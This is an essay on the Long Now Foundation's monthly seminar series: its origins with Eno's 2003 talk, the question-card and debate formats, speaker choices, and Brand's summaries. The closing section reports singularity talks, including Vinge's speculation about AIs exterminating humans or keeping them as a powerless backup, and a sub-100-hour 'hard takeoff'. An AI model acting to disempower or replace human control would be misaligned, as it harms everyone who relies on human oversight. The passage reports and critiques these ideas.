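# The Long Now Foundation's Seminars About Long-term Thinking: History and Format

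## Brian Eno's opening talk and the start of the series in 2003

The Seminars About Long-term Thinking, or SALT, are public talks that the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit, has put on roughly once a month since November 2003. The writer and editor Stewart Brand started them, and they continue in 2026 under the name Long Now Talks. Speakers have come from the sciences, history, politics and the arts, and the audience expects them all to connect their subject, sometimes loosely, with the distant past or future.

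### The foundation and its clock

The foundation grew out of a proposal for a clock. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who had built some of the fastest machines of the day, noticed that when people talked about the future, they always stopped at the year 2000. In *The Millennium Clock*, an essay for Wired magazine, Hillis (1995) wrote that the future had been shrinking by one year per year for his entire life. To counter this, he wanted to build a clock that would tick once a year, move its century hand once every hundred years and send out a cuckoo every millennium for 10,000 years. Brand began to think about what sort of organisation could look after such a clock, which the musician Brian Eno named the Clock of the Long Now.

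In 1996 a group of these friends, led by Brand, incorporated a nonprofit to promote long-term thinking and responsibility, according to the Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock*. Peter Schwartz, a futurist and founding board member, suggested a time frame of 10,000 years because humans have had a stable climate and advancing technology for about that long. Eno gave the foundation its name at a design meeting in 1997. The first prototype of the clock struck twice on New Year's Eve 1999 and is now in the Science Museum in London. The site for the full-sized clock is a mountain in west Texas.

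The foundation writes years with five digits, so 2003 becomes 02003. The journalist Scott Rosenberg (2003) reported in *Eno time* that the foundation adds the zero to avoid the "Y10K bug", a joke on the computer fault people feared at the turn of 2000, and to keep the longer span of time in readers' minds.

Brand was already well known for the Whole Earth Catalog, the do-it-yourself publication he created in 1968. The Long Now Foundation's *Civilizations with longer nows look after things better* calls Brand's 1999 book, *The Clock of the Long Now*, "a kind of founding manifesto". Eno had been a founding member of the rock band Roxy Music, produced records for U2 and Talking Heads, and coined the term "ambient music". He sat on the foundation's first board.

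### What Eno said

The first seminar took place on Friday 14 November 2003 in the Herbst Pavilion at Fort Mason, a former military site on the San Francisco waterfront. The foundation's announcement warned that it was not a concert, but Eno (2003) began his talk, *The Long Now*, with music. His record *Discreet Music* (1975) ran for thirty minutes and thirty-one seconds, the most he could fit on one side of an LP, because he wanted it to feel like a place that had always been there, without a beginning or an end. He made *Music for Airports* after being irritated by the cheerful tunes in a German airport, which seemed to him to avoid the subject of death so strenuously that they brought it to mind. He wanted music that would make listeners less attached to the present moment. Making that record, he said, showed him that much of his musical thinking was about the experience of time.

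The central idea of Eno's talk came from a party in New York. A taxi took him through darker and darker streets to what looked like the wrong address, and upstairs he found an expensive loft. He asked the hostess whether she liked living there. She said it was the best place she had ever lived, and he realised she meant only the space inside her four walls. Eno called this a small "here". A person with a big "here" counts the neighbourhood as home too, and still feels some responsibility for it after shutting the front door.

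He then noticed the same narrowness in the way young New York artists treated time. Their "now" ran from about the beginning of last week to the end of next week. When asked what they were working on, they would describe that morning's work, and most planned to leave the city as soon as they could. Eno found this short now exciting, but it worried him because people who live in it have little reason to begin projects or make agreements that take many years to produce results. He wrote in his notebook at the time that he wanted to be "living in a Big Here and a Long Now", an entry reprinted in the Long Now Foundation's *The Long Now, now* (2014). The foundation later gave the long now a definite length. Eno told the audience that civilisation goes back about 10,000 years, so the foundation's members decided to act as though they were in the middle of a 20,000-year cycle.

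Eno used these two pairs to argue that people across the culture had become good at the big here. They enjoyed the music, food, ideas and therapies of other societies, and felt considerable empathy with people far away. Over the same period, he argued, they had lost empathy across time and now felt little connection with their ancestors or descendants. In his blunter summary for the Long Now Foundation (2003), Brand wrote that the present generation has the greatest power in history and apparently the shortest vision, and called the combination lethal.

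Eno gave little support for this historical claim. A taste for foreign cooking is weak evidence of concern for foreigners, and he offered no measure of how much earlier generations cared about their descendants. When a questioner asked for a past example of such thinking, he told a story about New College, Oxford, whose builders supposedly planted a grove of oaks to replace the hall's roof beams five centuries later. The story is more useful as a parable than as evidence. Hillis had also told it in his 1995 essay, but he placed the repair in the nineteenth century, while Eno placed it about twenty years before his talk.

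Eno's argument about incentives was stronger, and it did not depend on a decline in empathy. He said that company directors fear the quarterly results and politicians fear the next opinion poll. A politician has little reason to start a plan that will not produce results within one term, and the worst outcome is one that produces them while the opposition is in office. He also drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which found that rivals who meet repeatedly nearly always come to cooperate. In the First World War, British and German troops who faced each other for weeks stopped shelling one another, until their commanders began rotating units to prevent such understandings. Eno concluded that people who expect to be together for a long time treat each other better. The analogy is limited because the soldiers could reward and punish one another,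 while nobody living in the year 12003 will be able to do either to us.

During the talk, Eno acted out four characters who misunderstand the foundation. The Realist wants predictions, which the foundation does not offer. The Pessimist thinks there will be no future. Eno admitted to being this character much of the time, but said that if the Pessimist is wrong, it would have been a good idea to do something. The Optimist, whom Eno modelled on Voltaire's Dr Pangloss and thought particularly American, sees no point in interfering because everything will turn out well. The Designer believes that clever people can plan the future for everybody else. Eno instead described the foundation's aim as a habit of thought. He said people build the future every day by what they do and fail to do, and can choose whether to look at what they are building.

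Eno used the clock as an example of how such a habit might form, since anyone who objects that a dark age or an earthquake could stop it has already begun to think about the next 10,000 years. He had worked on its bells and noticed that ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 different orders, nearly one for each day in 10,000 years (they would run out about 65 years early). Hillis supplied a procedure for generating all the orders without a repeat, so the clock could play a different sequence every day.

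An audience member who signed himself Little Mike asked whether it was rather effete to dwell on the future when so much needed doing in the present. Eno granted that he should have dealt with the point better, and replied that the purpose was to think about the present more productively, as something connected to its consequences. Near the end, he gave a more telling answer when he discussed nuclear waste. The foundation had considered Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site where the American government meant to store waste safely for 10,000 years, and had concluded that this was the wrong time frame because nobody could verify such a promise. It would be better to build something that worked for perhaps a hundred years and then think again. Eno presented the long now as a span to keep in mind when making decisions, and he was wary of plans that tried to fix everything across that whole span.

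### Hillis's bug

Brand's summary also includes a reply from Hillis, who proposed that our thinking about long-term responsibility has a bug, which we need to find and fix. He did not say what the bug might be. He compared the current effort to the fumbling period before the Royal Society began to work out how to do science. (Brand placed the Society in the 18th century, but it dates from 1660.) The word "bug" is hopeful to a programmer because it implies that short-sightedness is a specific fault with a cause somebody can locate, not simply human nature.

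Hillis probably did not make the remark in front of the crowd. The transcript of the public evening contains Eno's talk and his answers to written questions, and Hillis does not speak in it. Brand's summary also reports comments from several other people before it turns to the Friday night talk as a separate event. One was the publisher Tim O'Reilly's precept "Buy where you shop", aimed at people who try on clothes in a local store and then order them more cheaply online. A month later Schwartz (2003), the second speaker, mentioned a "little seminar" the night before with sponsors and foundation people, and quoted something Hillis had said there. A similar private gathering in November would explain where the remark came from.

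### The crowd at Fort Mason

Brand reported that some 750 people got into the pavilion and that the hosts turned away another 400 to 500. Two bloggers who were there broadly support his account. Eric Meyer, in *Tantek == Spanking?* (2003), also put the number inside at about 750, in a hall with space for 700, but he thought that three or four times as many had stood in line. That would mean 2,250 to 3,000 people, roughly double Brand's total. Neither Brand nor Meyer described an actual count, so the number left outside is uncertain, but their agreement makes the figure of 750 fairly reliable.

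Rosenberg found the queue stretching from the pavilion doors to the gate of the parking lot. Hillis and Kevin Kelly, the technology writer, were handing out programmes and warning people that they might not get in. Rosenberg wrote that some of those who missed a seat could listen over loudspeakers in a bigger room next door while they looked at an exhibition of Annie Leibovitz's celebrity photographs. Becker (2004) reported in the magazine Electronic Musician that Eno seemed surprised by the turnout and apologised to those who had waited in vain.

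According to Brand, the only publicity for the talk was email that friends forwarded to each other, blog posts, and one radio programme, Michael Krasny's *Forum*. One of those emails survives as *Eno in 1st Long-term Thinking seminar of the Long Now Foundation*. Ten days before the talk, Graps (2003) saw the notice on the blog Boing Boing and sent it to a mailing list of extropians, enthusiasts for extending human life and abilities through technology. Eno's fame must account for much of the crowd, and the way the news spread suggests that many of the rest already moved in Bay Area technology circles.

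Eno coined the phrase "the long now" and gave the first talk, but Brand launched the series, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Talks* page. Brand also ran it. He opened the second evening, put the audience's questions to Schwartz, and continued to find and invite speakers. Eno was careful not to take too much credit for the foundation either, telling his listeners, "I don't want to give the impression that I started the whole thing".

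### The purpose and the first fourteen talks

The Long Now Foundation's *Seminars About Long-term Thinking*, an early page for the series, said the talks were meant to build a coherent and compelling body of ideas that would help nudge civilisation towards making long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare". Brand used the same words in a question he put to Edge, a website where scientists and writers exchange ideas. The aim is very large for a monthly lecture, and the foundation set no test of whether the talks had helped achieve it.

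The practical plan was modest. There would be a talk at Fort Mason on the second Friday of every month, with a coffee bar open beforehand. Admission was free, though the foundation welcomed a $10 donation because each evening cost it thousands of dollars. The first notice listed speakers as far as May 2004, and all of them appeared. The musician and performance artist Laurie Anderson, whom the early publicity also promised, did not, and her name is absent from the Long Now Foundation's *Seminar List View*, which runs to 2024. The first fourteen talks were these:

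| Programme date | Speaker | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov 2003 | Brian Eno | The Long Now |
| 12 Dec 2003 | Peter Schwartz | The Art of the Really Long View |
| 9 Jan 2004 | George Dyson | There's Plenty of Room at the Top (on large-scale computing) |
| 13 Feb 2004 | James Dewar | Long-term Policy Analysis |
| 12 Mar 2004 | Rusty Schweickart | The Asteroid Threat Over the Next 100,000 Years |
| 9 Apr 2004 | Daniel Janzen | Third World Conservation: It's ALL Gardening |
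| 14 May 2004 | David Rumsey | Mapping Time |
| 11 Jun 2004 | Bruce Sterling | The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole |
| 9 Jul 2004 | Jill Tarter | The Search for Extra-terrestrial Intelligence: Necessarily a Long-term Strategy |
| 13 Aug 2004 | Phillip Longman | The Depopulation Problem |
| 10 Sep 2004 | Danny Hillis | Progress on the 10,000-year Clock |
| 15 Oct 2004 | Paul Hawken | The Long Green |
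| 12 Nov 2004 | Michael West | The Prospects of Human Life Extension |
| 3 Dec 2004 | Ken Dychtwald | The Consequences of Human Life Extension |

Eno, Schwartz and Hillis were insiders, and they spoke about the foundation's own ideas and its clock. Schwartz's talk followed directly from Eno's. He worked in scenario planning, which helps companies and governments prepare for several possible futures, usually no more than 25 years away, and Brand had asked him to apply it to centuries. Schwartz argued that good and powerful ideas have done the most to shape history over such spans, and that a better future is one that leaves people more options. He also returned to Eno's cast of characters, describing himself as a realistic optimist. His parents had survived the concentration camps and he was born in a refugee camp, so he found it hard not to believe in progress.

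The other speakers worked on very different timescales. Dewar ran a new centre for thinking 35 to 200 years ahead at RAND, the American policy research institute. His examples of successful long-term planning, which the Long Now Foundation (2004) listed afterwards, included the US Constitution, the Panama Canal and the Marshall Plan. A month later Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, considered a span ten times as long as the foundation's own. He said humanity has the knowledge and ability to prevent large extinctions from asteroids, but not yet the will. Brand, in *Rusty Schweickart*, counted some 240 people at the talk, which was held at the Presidio Officers Club. Schweickart left the next day to lobby Congress.

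Sterling, a science-fiction writer, spoke about the singularity, a supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Longman spoke about falling birth rates. The Long Now Foundation's *The Depopulation Problem* quotes him as expecting the parents of the future to be disproportionately people at odds with modern life, who ignore the costs of a large family or reject secular values out of religious or chauvinistic conviction. In the year's last two talks, West considered whether people might live much longer, and Dychtwald considered what would follow if they did.

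## How an evening runs: the talk, the question cards and the debates

Schwartz's talk on 12 December 2003 was the second in the series, so Brand still had to explain the format to the audience. The Long Now Foundation's rough transcript includes his instructions, with his name written as "Stewart Brian".

### The question cards

Brand gave no introduction, because everyone already had one on a printed card. The back of the card had space for a question, which people could write at any time and hand to a volunteer. The volunteers took the cards to Brand, who would put the questions to Schwartz at the end. He asked people to sign their questions and stand when he called their names, so that Schwartz and the audience could see who had asked. People could also use the card to suggest improvements or leave an email address to hear about later talks. Kelly had already noticed that the card also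 listed the coming talks, so anyone who handed in a question lost the schedule. Brand encouraged people to get a blank card from a volunteer or a neighbour.

Schwartz then talked about how to think centuries ahead. Nehrlich (2003), in *A talk by Peter Schwartz*, wrote that he had arrived sceptical because technology seemed to be changing too fast for anyone to plan that far. He left with more questions than predictions, including whether societies will treat people who do terrible things as evil or as mentally ill, and how a world government could win the loyalty that people feel towards a tribe. Schwartz also wondered whether his generation would be the first to leave its children fewer options. Nehrlich thought this was too gloomy, and cited the internet and cheap flights as evidence against it.

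Brand got through more than a dozen questions that night. He grouped related ones, had both questioners stand, and added follow-ups of his own. When Schwartz said that most corporations do no long-term planning, Brand asked which ones did it well, and then which governments did. Schwartz named Singapore. The sharpest question on the cards was how to hold futurists accountable. Schwartz admitted that a book about some of his early work was an embarrassment. He said the test was whether anybody had made better choices as a result, because anyone who offers several scenarios can easily get the future right. That test also makes a futurist's failures very hard to find.

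The routine had changed little ten years later. In *SALT*, an interview with Edge, Brand (2014) described a talk of "the better part of an hour" to an audience of usually more than 500. Kelly now went through the cards and handed them to Brand as the talk finished. Brand then joined the speaker on stage for half an hour and asked his own questions as well as the audience's. A notice on the events site Upcoming (2008) gives much the same length, with doors opening at 7 and the event running for about an hour and a half from 7.30.

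With question cards instead of a microphone in the aisle, nobody can use a question to make a speech, shy people can take part, and Kelly and Brand can spend the half hour on the questions they think best. Brand also liked that naming the questioners made them "part of the show".

The drawback is that two men at the centre of the foundation choose which questions the speaker has to answer. The audience cannot see the cards they leave out, and a questioner who gets an evasive answer has no microphone to press the point. Schwartz did invite one man to reply in 2003, and found that they had been talking about different things. Schwartz was criticising intelligent design, the argument that life shows the work of a creator, and the questioner had apparently taken him to mean better products. Usually only Brand could follow up, and he was often the speaker's friend. Schwartz began his talk by thanking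 Brand for decades of friendship and collaboration, some of it at Global Business Network, the scenario-planning firm that Schwartz co-founded. The card about accountability is evidence that Brand did not pick only easy questions, but outsiders cannot tell how many harder ones went unread.

### The meeting on Thursday night

On Thursday, the day before his public talk, Schwartz went through his slides with nine others, including Brand, Hillis, Kelly, the map collector David Rumsey and some of the series' sponsors. The Long Now Foundation's *The Art Of The Really Long View* (2003) uses Brand's notes on this meeting as its summary of the Friday talk, so a reader who misses the word "Thursday" will mistake a private conversation among ten people for the public event.

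The Thursday conversation went beyond rehearsing Friday's talk. Schwartz separated powerful ideas, which spread and last, from good ones, and the group asked how anyone could have told the two apart in advance. Brand thought that in 1890 most of them would have picked communism over capitalism as the idea likelier to turn out well. Hillis proposed that bad powerful ideas are collective hallucinations that hide reality, while good ones have checks against reality built in, as markets do. In Nehrlich's account of the Friday talk, communism is an example of a powerful idea that was not good, and Brand's point about 1890 does not appear. Schwartz did repeat on stage Leighton Read's joke from Thursday that denial is a special case of optimism, crediting it to a sponsor.

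The Long Now Foundation later offered its larger sponsors dinner with the speaker after each talk, according to a notice in its *Synthetic Biology Debate* (2008).

### Ferguson against Schwartz

In the same 2003 talk, Schwartz described a book by the British historian Niall Ferguson, who had asked what would have happened if Britain had stayed out of the First World War. On 28 April 2008 the two men debated human progress on stage at Fort Mason's Cowell Theater.

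Brand later used this evening to explain the foundation's debate rules to Edge. The audience decides who goes first, by a show of hands and some yelling, so the debaters do not know the order until they are on stage. The first speaker has 15 minutes to make a case. The opponent then asks questions for ten minutes, and is supposed to draw the argument out, not attack it. The opponent must then summarise the argument to the first speaker's satisfaction. They swap roles and repeat the procedure. Brand also brings in the audience's questions, and nobody declares a winner.

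Having to summarize each other's arguments stops the debaters from attacking a weak version of what the other person said. A stubborn debater could reject every summary, but that would look bad in front of several hundred people. A more serious limit is that a summary can be accurate even if the claim it describes is false. The summaries show whether the debaters have understood each other, but the audience still has to work out who has the facts right.

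The Long Now Foundation's *Historian vs. Futurist on Human Progress* (2008) reports that Ferguson opened by saying that only 6 per cent of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Historians therefore have far more people to learn from than futurists do. In his book *The War of the World*, he had found that the 20th century's worst violence came when economic volatility, ethnic conflict and a failing empire coincided. All three were still present, and science might have made the violence more deadly. He also accused Schwartz of "heuristic bias" in *The Art of the Long View*, meaning that Schwartz had mistaken his own experience for a general pattern. The book had a whole chapter on "the global teenager", Ferguson said, because Schwartz had been a teenager when teenagers mattered. He admitted that historians have their own bias, which is to expect great events to have great causes.

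Schwartz said he had planned to write a book called *The Case for Optimism*, but reading Ferguson had derailed it, and he had been struggling with the problem for 18 months. He still thought that history mostly brings improvement, though people could always get things wrong. By his figures, violence killed 5 per cent of humans in the first half of the 20th century and 0.2 per cent in the second. He added that the Cold War had ended quietly, China had taken off, and women had gained their freedom. Ferguson asked whether people had not said the same before 1914, when they thought trade and technology had made war impossible. Schwartz agreed that the parallel was worrying.

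Their positions conflict less than they seem to. Ferguson's claim was about what happens when three causes coincide, so fifty fairly peaceful years do not refute it if the causes did not coincide in that time. The danger of another catastrophe does not show that the progress was unreal, either. Schwartz's argument was weaker when he again gave his family's history as the reason for his optimism, which is the sort of reasoning from personal experience that Ferguson had complained about. Ferguson called Schwartz Pangloss and himself Cassandra, which was a little unfair because Cassandra's prophecies came true.

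The last question from the audience was which attitude is more useful. Schwartz said that optimism lets people imagine how to overcome problems and so motivates them to try. Ferguson said that people must always concentrate on the worst case, and that they will learn from history what it looks like.

### Nuclear power and synthetic biology

The foundation's 2008 account mentions neither the audience's vote nor the summaries, so the evidence for the full rules that evening is Brand's recollection six years later. A debate on nuclear power at the Herbst Theatre on 13 January 2006 is better documented. Brand set out the main rules beforehand in a note, which the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes reprinted in *More On Long Now Debate on Nuclear Energy* (2006). He explained that the speaking order mattered because it framed the question. Ralph Cavanagh, an energy expert at the Natural Resources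 Defense Council who opposed expanding nuclear power, should perhaps begin if the audience wanted to ask whether it was too risky, and Schwartz might go first if they wanted to ask whether it should be an option for dealing with climate change.

They chose Schwartz, who argued in the Long Now Foundation's *Nuclear Power, Climate Change and the Next 10,000 Years* (2006) that warming could set off a sudden shift to a colder, drier and windier world within a decade. The planet might then support only 2 billion people instead of 6.5 billion, with war causing most of the losses. He said renewables could not meet the growing demand for energy, which left coal or nuclear for electricity. When Cavanagh asked about waste, Schwartz said that concrete casks at the existing plants were working, and that later technology could use the contents as fuel. Cavanagh then summarised the case to Schwartz's satisfaction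 and improved it by adding recent findings on carbon dioxide that Schwartz had left out.

Cavanagh agreed that the climate was in danger and that nuclear power should not be taboo. But he objected that the industry depended on subsidies, loan guarantees and protection from liability, and had never competed in an open market. He wanted governments to limit emissions and let the best technologies win. Schwartz summarised this in turn, and Cavanagh accepted the summary. Brand found Cavanagh persuasive on competition, and Schwartz on the climate and the relative readiness of nuclear power. Since an emissions limit would favour any clean source that could cover its costs, a listener could accept both arguments.

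The synthetic biology debate took place on 17 November 2008 (Darnovsky, *Synthetic Biology Debate*, 2008). Drew Endy, a bioengineer, wanted to make living things easy to engineer from standard DNA parts, of which 3,500 were already free to use. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, replied that people need about a generation to understand a new technology, and that this one was moving much faster. He pointed to synthetic chemicals, which a few large companies came to control and governments then used in war. He wanted strict containment and no commercial use, but when Endy asked whether there was anything it was all right to make in a vat, Thomas said that beer was fine.

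The two agreed that commercial patents should not dominate the field. They made statements and questioned each other, but the Long Now Foundation doesn't mention a vote or summaries, so it is unclear whether they followed the same rules.

Supporters from these two debates, or others who shared their views, later spoke without an opponent. In September 2007 the foundation hosted Gwyneth Cravens, a former anti-nuclear protester, and Rip Anderson, the expert who had changed her mind (Long Now Foundation, *Nuclear Footprint*, 2007). Endy returned alone in September 2014, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Drew Endy's Hollywood Dreams for Synthetic Biology* called him an "evangelist". Cavanagh and Thomas each appear only once in the Long Now Foundation's list of talks to 2024.

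### Whom Brand invited

Brand told Edge that the foundation did not pay its speakers. They got "visibility in a serious context" and a good audience. Many were authors, some on book tours, because he wanted talks backed by the amount of research that goes into a book. He hoped the long-term frame would push them beyond the talk they had already given many times. He mixed famous speakers, such as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with people the audience did not know yet, such as the economist Mariana Mazzucato. He thought people would trust him with an unfamiliar speaker as long as he did not disappoint them twice in a row.

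The choices also followed Brand's own interests. Udell (2009), in *Stewart Brand's Whole Earth Discipline*, wrote that he had enjoyed every seminar but understood what Brand was doing only when Brand took the stage in October 2009 to present a new book. The book drew on several earlier talks, including Robert Neuwirth's on squatter cities and Stephen Lansing's on Balinese irrigation, and it defended nuclear power and genetic engineering, which Brand had once distrusted. The speakers may have changed his mind, or he may have invited people who were already moving in the same direction, and probably both happened. The one-sided evenings on nuclear power and synthetic biology fit this change in his views.

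Anne Neuberger, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), spoke in August 2014. Edward Snowden had leaked details of the agency's mass surveillance the year before, and the agency wanted to engage with the public. Brand said both that the agency had made a surprising approach and that he had invited her. By his account, Neuberger contrasted the immediate need to deal with threats with the longer-term need for privacy norms and responsible government. He thought the seminar gave her "permission" to talk in this way.

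It may have done, and an official who has to discuss privacy over decades cannot answer every question by citing a current threat. But a long view can also be comfortable for an agency, because it moves the conversation from what the agency did last year to what governments in general ought to do. Brand reported no admission or new fact from the talk. He did say that the agency had helped to cause the public's mistrust, though he mostly blamed Snowden. On this evidence, the NSA got a friendly platform, and there is little sign of candour. Brand already had a better format in the 2006 rules, which would have required Neuberger to state a critic's case against the agency until the critic was satisfied.

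His claim to offer a range of speakers is easier to test. The table uses the Long Now Foundation's programme for 2004, its later list for 2014 and, for recent talks, its podcast feed (Long Now Foundation, 2025). The last column counts people who founded the foundation or helped run it, since the lists do not mark board members.

| Period | Talks | Speakers | Women | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
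| January to December 2004 | 12 | 12 | 1 (Jill Tarter) | 1 (Hillis) |
| 2014, before the December film show | 11 | 13 | 4 | 3 (Eno, Hillis, Kelly) |
| Podcasts from May 2025 to March 2026 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The share of women among the speakers rose from one in twelve in 2004 to about a third in 2014 and has stayed near that level, although the numbers are so small that one or two invitations could change it noticeably. Insiders were nearly a quarter of the speakers in 2014, which is a lot for a series meant to bring in current thinkers from outside. All five participants in the three debates were men, and Schwartz, a founding board member, appeared in two of them.

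## Stewart Brand's summaries and the talks on artificial intelligence

After each seminar, Brand wrote a summary for people who had not been there. He told Edge in 2014 that this was the hardest part of the job for him, because he had to compress an hour's talk into "a couple hundred words". According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Salt Summaries*, he sent each summary to the SALT email list a few days after the event, and the foundation put it on its blog. *Bruce Sterling* (Brand, 2004), his account of that year's singularity talk, appeared three days later. Anyone could join the list, as Brand explained in a Long Now Foundation announcement (2019), although Edge's introduction to the 2014 interview describes the summaries as emails to members.

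The summaries of the talks by Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Bruce Sterling run to about 670, 790 and 960 words, not counting an advance notice at the top of Sterling's. They are three to five times as long as the "couple hundred" words Brand suggested, but still much shorter than an hour-long talk, which has perhaps 8,000 words.

When Brand was out of town, Kevin Kelly or the forecaster Paul Saffo wrote the summaries, as Brand (2013) explained on his website. Kelly also summarized an evening in October 2005 when Brand was on stage questioning the physicist Freeman Dyson and his children Esther and George, and the foundation's blog credits him in *Freeman and Esther Dyson*. Other credits have disappeared. An older copy of the summary of Kurzweil's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) ends with Brand's name, but the foundation's current page and podcast feed have the same text without a signature, so readers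 have to guess who "I" is in "I asked him."

In 2011 the foundation's staff collected the first 100 or so of Brand's summaries in a book, *SALT Summaries*, with a foreword by Brian Eno. The paperback came out on 19 September and has 318 pages, or about three per talk, according to a bookseller's listing. Brand called it the most condensed writing he had ever done. The Kindle edition cost $2.99, and the foundation planned to add the latest summaries every six months.

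### Vinge and the failure of software

The singularity was an awkward subject for the foundation, because if nobody can know anything about the world after about 2035, there is little point in thinking about the year 12000. Brand had seen this difficulty before the series began. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book, he wrote that the mere prospect of such an event already changed behaviour, because people treated the coming decades as unknowable and began to admire haste. He found the singularity frightening and assumed that humanity would "somehow dodge it or finesse it", partly through early warning. Three of the speakers he invited between 2004 and 2007 took it as their main subject.

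Vinge, a science-fiction writer who had taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, had popularized the idea of the singularity. He gave his talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, at the Cowell Theater on 15 February 2007. According to the foundation's summary, he began by saying that he still thought a singularity in the next few decades was the most likely outcome. But it would make long-term thinking impractical, so for this audience he described futures in which it never happened.

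Vinge called the common starting point the "Age of Failed Dreams". He explained how it would come about in the notes he posted for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). Programmers fail to write software that can exploit faster hardware. Big projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them, and a bug in an automatic control system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down, so Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, fails even though no physical limit prevents it from continuing. Materials research then stagnates for lack of new computers. People end up with superb entertainment and some very large databases but no strong AI, and Vinge imagined nerds wandering around old people's homes in 2040 and asking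 where the singularity was.

The premise has not held up well. Software improved so much that in August 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that we are already in the singularity. *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), from the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, mocked his claim.

Vinge then showed three ways history might continue without a singularity. He drew each as a line on a graph of human population against the largest single source of power, covering 50,000 years into the past and 50,000 into the future.

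In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. After one "bad afternoon", the survivors are back in the Stone Age and slowly die out.

"The Golden Age" is a much happier scenario. The population settles at about 3 billion, and education and good communications make people wiser. Vinge wanted longevity research to be a high priority in this scenario, because someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to look after the future. He was imagining old people who stay youthful, a kind of person nobody has ever met, and he rejected the idea that they would deaden society.

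In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries alternate, and the heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost tools.

His remedy for all three was to settle other parts of the solar system. He thought we know very little about which risks are deadly, because we have only one civilisation to observe. In his notes, he made a comparison with the Framingham study, which followed the health of people in one Massachusetts town for decades. Researchers can find out which diets are dangerous by studying thousands of people, which no one could learn from their own life alone. Similarly, hundreds of independent settlements, exchanging their experiences by radio, could learn from one another's catastrophes.

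### What Brand kept and what he changed

Vinge's notes are a good check on Brand's summary. They are in effect his slides, with at least one addition from 2008. He certainly said things that he did not write down, so something that appears only in the summary may be an ad lib by Vinge or an illustration by Brand.

In his summary of Vinge's talk, Brand kept the structure, the names of the scenarios and the best lines. His most serious omission is the word "non-catastrophic". Vinge wrote that the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and he referred readers to the astronomer Martin Rees's book on the many ways things could go wrong. Without that word, Vinge appears to have thought a singularity more likely than any other outcome, including a disaster that comes first. Brand also attributed the change to AI alone, while Vinge's definition allowed for people who become superhuman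 themselves.

Brand's summary also omits some of Vinge's reasoning. It says that hardware begins to lag after software fails, but not that a lack of customers connects the two. It drops the Framingham study, so the settlements seem to be only a lifeboat, though Vinge also meant them as a source of evidence. It also leaves out Vinge's admission that cheap access to space would be close to a weapon of mass destruction, and his fear that a military arms race was the most likely way to get it.

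Brand's summary sharpened two of Vinge's judgements. Brand reported that Vinge thought the Wheel of Time the most probable scenario, but in the notes Vinge said only that it was much more plausible than the Golden Age, and he also called a return to nuclear confrontation "very plausible". Brand applied the phrase "gold-plated sham" to NASA, whereas Vinge had used it to describe talk of sending humans into space while a launch cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram.

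The notes don't include the summary's examples of failed software projects at the FBI and the tax service, or its comparison of the Golden Age with Wikipedia. The summary's most important addition is a passage about whether AIs would exterminate us. Vinge doubted it because he thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, since we can function without being connected to everything. When Brand asked in the question period how long AIs might be clever enough to destroy us but not yet wise enough to keep us, Vinge answered, "About four hours."

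The audience presumably laughed, but the number fits what Vinge had argued elsewhere. In his notes for an earlier lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he defined a "hard takeoff" as a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning, and he called it a very bad thing. Four hours is reassuring only if the machines need longer than that to do the damage. The backup argument is weak in any case, because it gives an AI a reason to keep some humans alive, perhaps a few thousand on an island, but no reason to leave them in charge of anything.

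Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, discussed the talk the next day and quoted the line from the notes with "non-catastrophic" intact, so its readers got a more accurate idea of Vinge's forecast than Brand's readers did. In March, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted a notice, *Vinge* (2007), that introduced him as the originator of the singularity, which was too generous by Sterling's account.

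### Sterling and Kurzweil

Sterling traced the idea of the singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann, who talked in the 1950s about technology accelerating beyond social control or comprehension. In the foundation's summary of Sterling's talk *The Singularity* (2004), he calls it an end-of-history notion that was already "showing its age". He says computer networks had grown wildly but water networks had not, and the world of 2004 was still intelligible. The idea reminded him of the dot-com bubble because it had no business model.

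His main objection was that its supporters never define "intelligence". If you leave the central term vague, he said, it is easy to divide by zero and get infinite speed. He also suspected that the idea flatters clever people, who enjoy hearing that more cleverness would make them godlike. The complaint about definitions is fair, but it does not refute Vinge's prediction. People could recognise a machine that was better than they are at inventing things, and it might change the world very quickly, even if philosophers still disagreed about what intelligence is.

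Sterling identified three earlier events of the same kind: the atomic bomb, which was sudden, changed the world and seemed to promise a new era; LSD, which felt as if it changed the world; and computer viruses, which multiply exponentially. In his view, LSD had largely gone, and the bomb had become one of our many tools and problems. These cases are good evidence that people exaggerate new technologies, but poor evidence about AI, because Vinge's argument depends on AI designing better versions of itself, which bombs and drugs cannot do.

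He did not think the danger was imaginary, however. The industrialisation of human thought was something he "actually" worried about, and he considered how a society might slow a runaway technology:

- It could honour scientists for restraint, with something like a Nobel Prize for relinquishing dangerous work.
- It could destroy the prestige of science by commercialising it, which would turn researchers into mercenaries. Sterling admitted that this would still be dangerous.
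- After a technology had levelled a few cities, a world government could suppress it with intense surveillance and prison camps. Benevolent non-governmental organisations might do the same job more gently.

Only the prize looks attractive, and it would work only if ambitious scientists wanted it more than the discovery. AI research has since become thoroughly commercial without slowing down. Still, one listener mainly remembered the list. In September 2004 a user called lodurr wrote in a MetaFilter discussion, *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), that Sterling's key point was how many people and institutions would have to let a singularity happen, and ranked the missing definition second.

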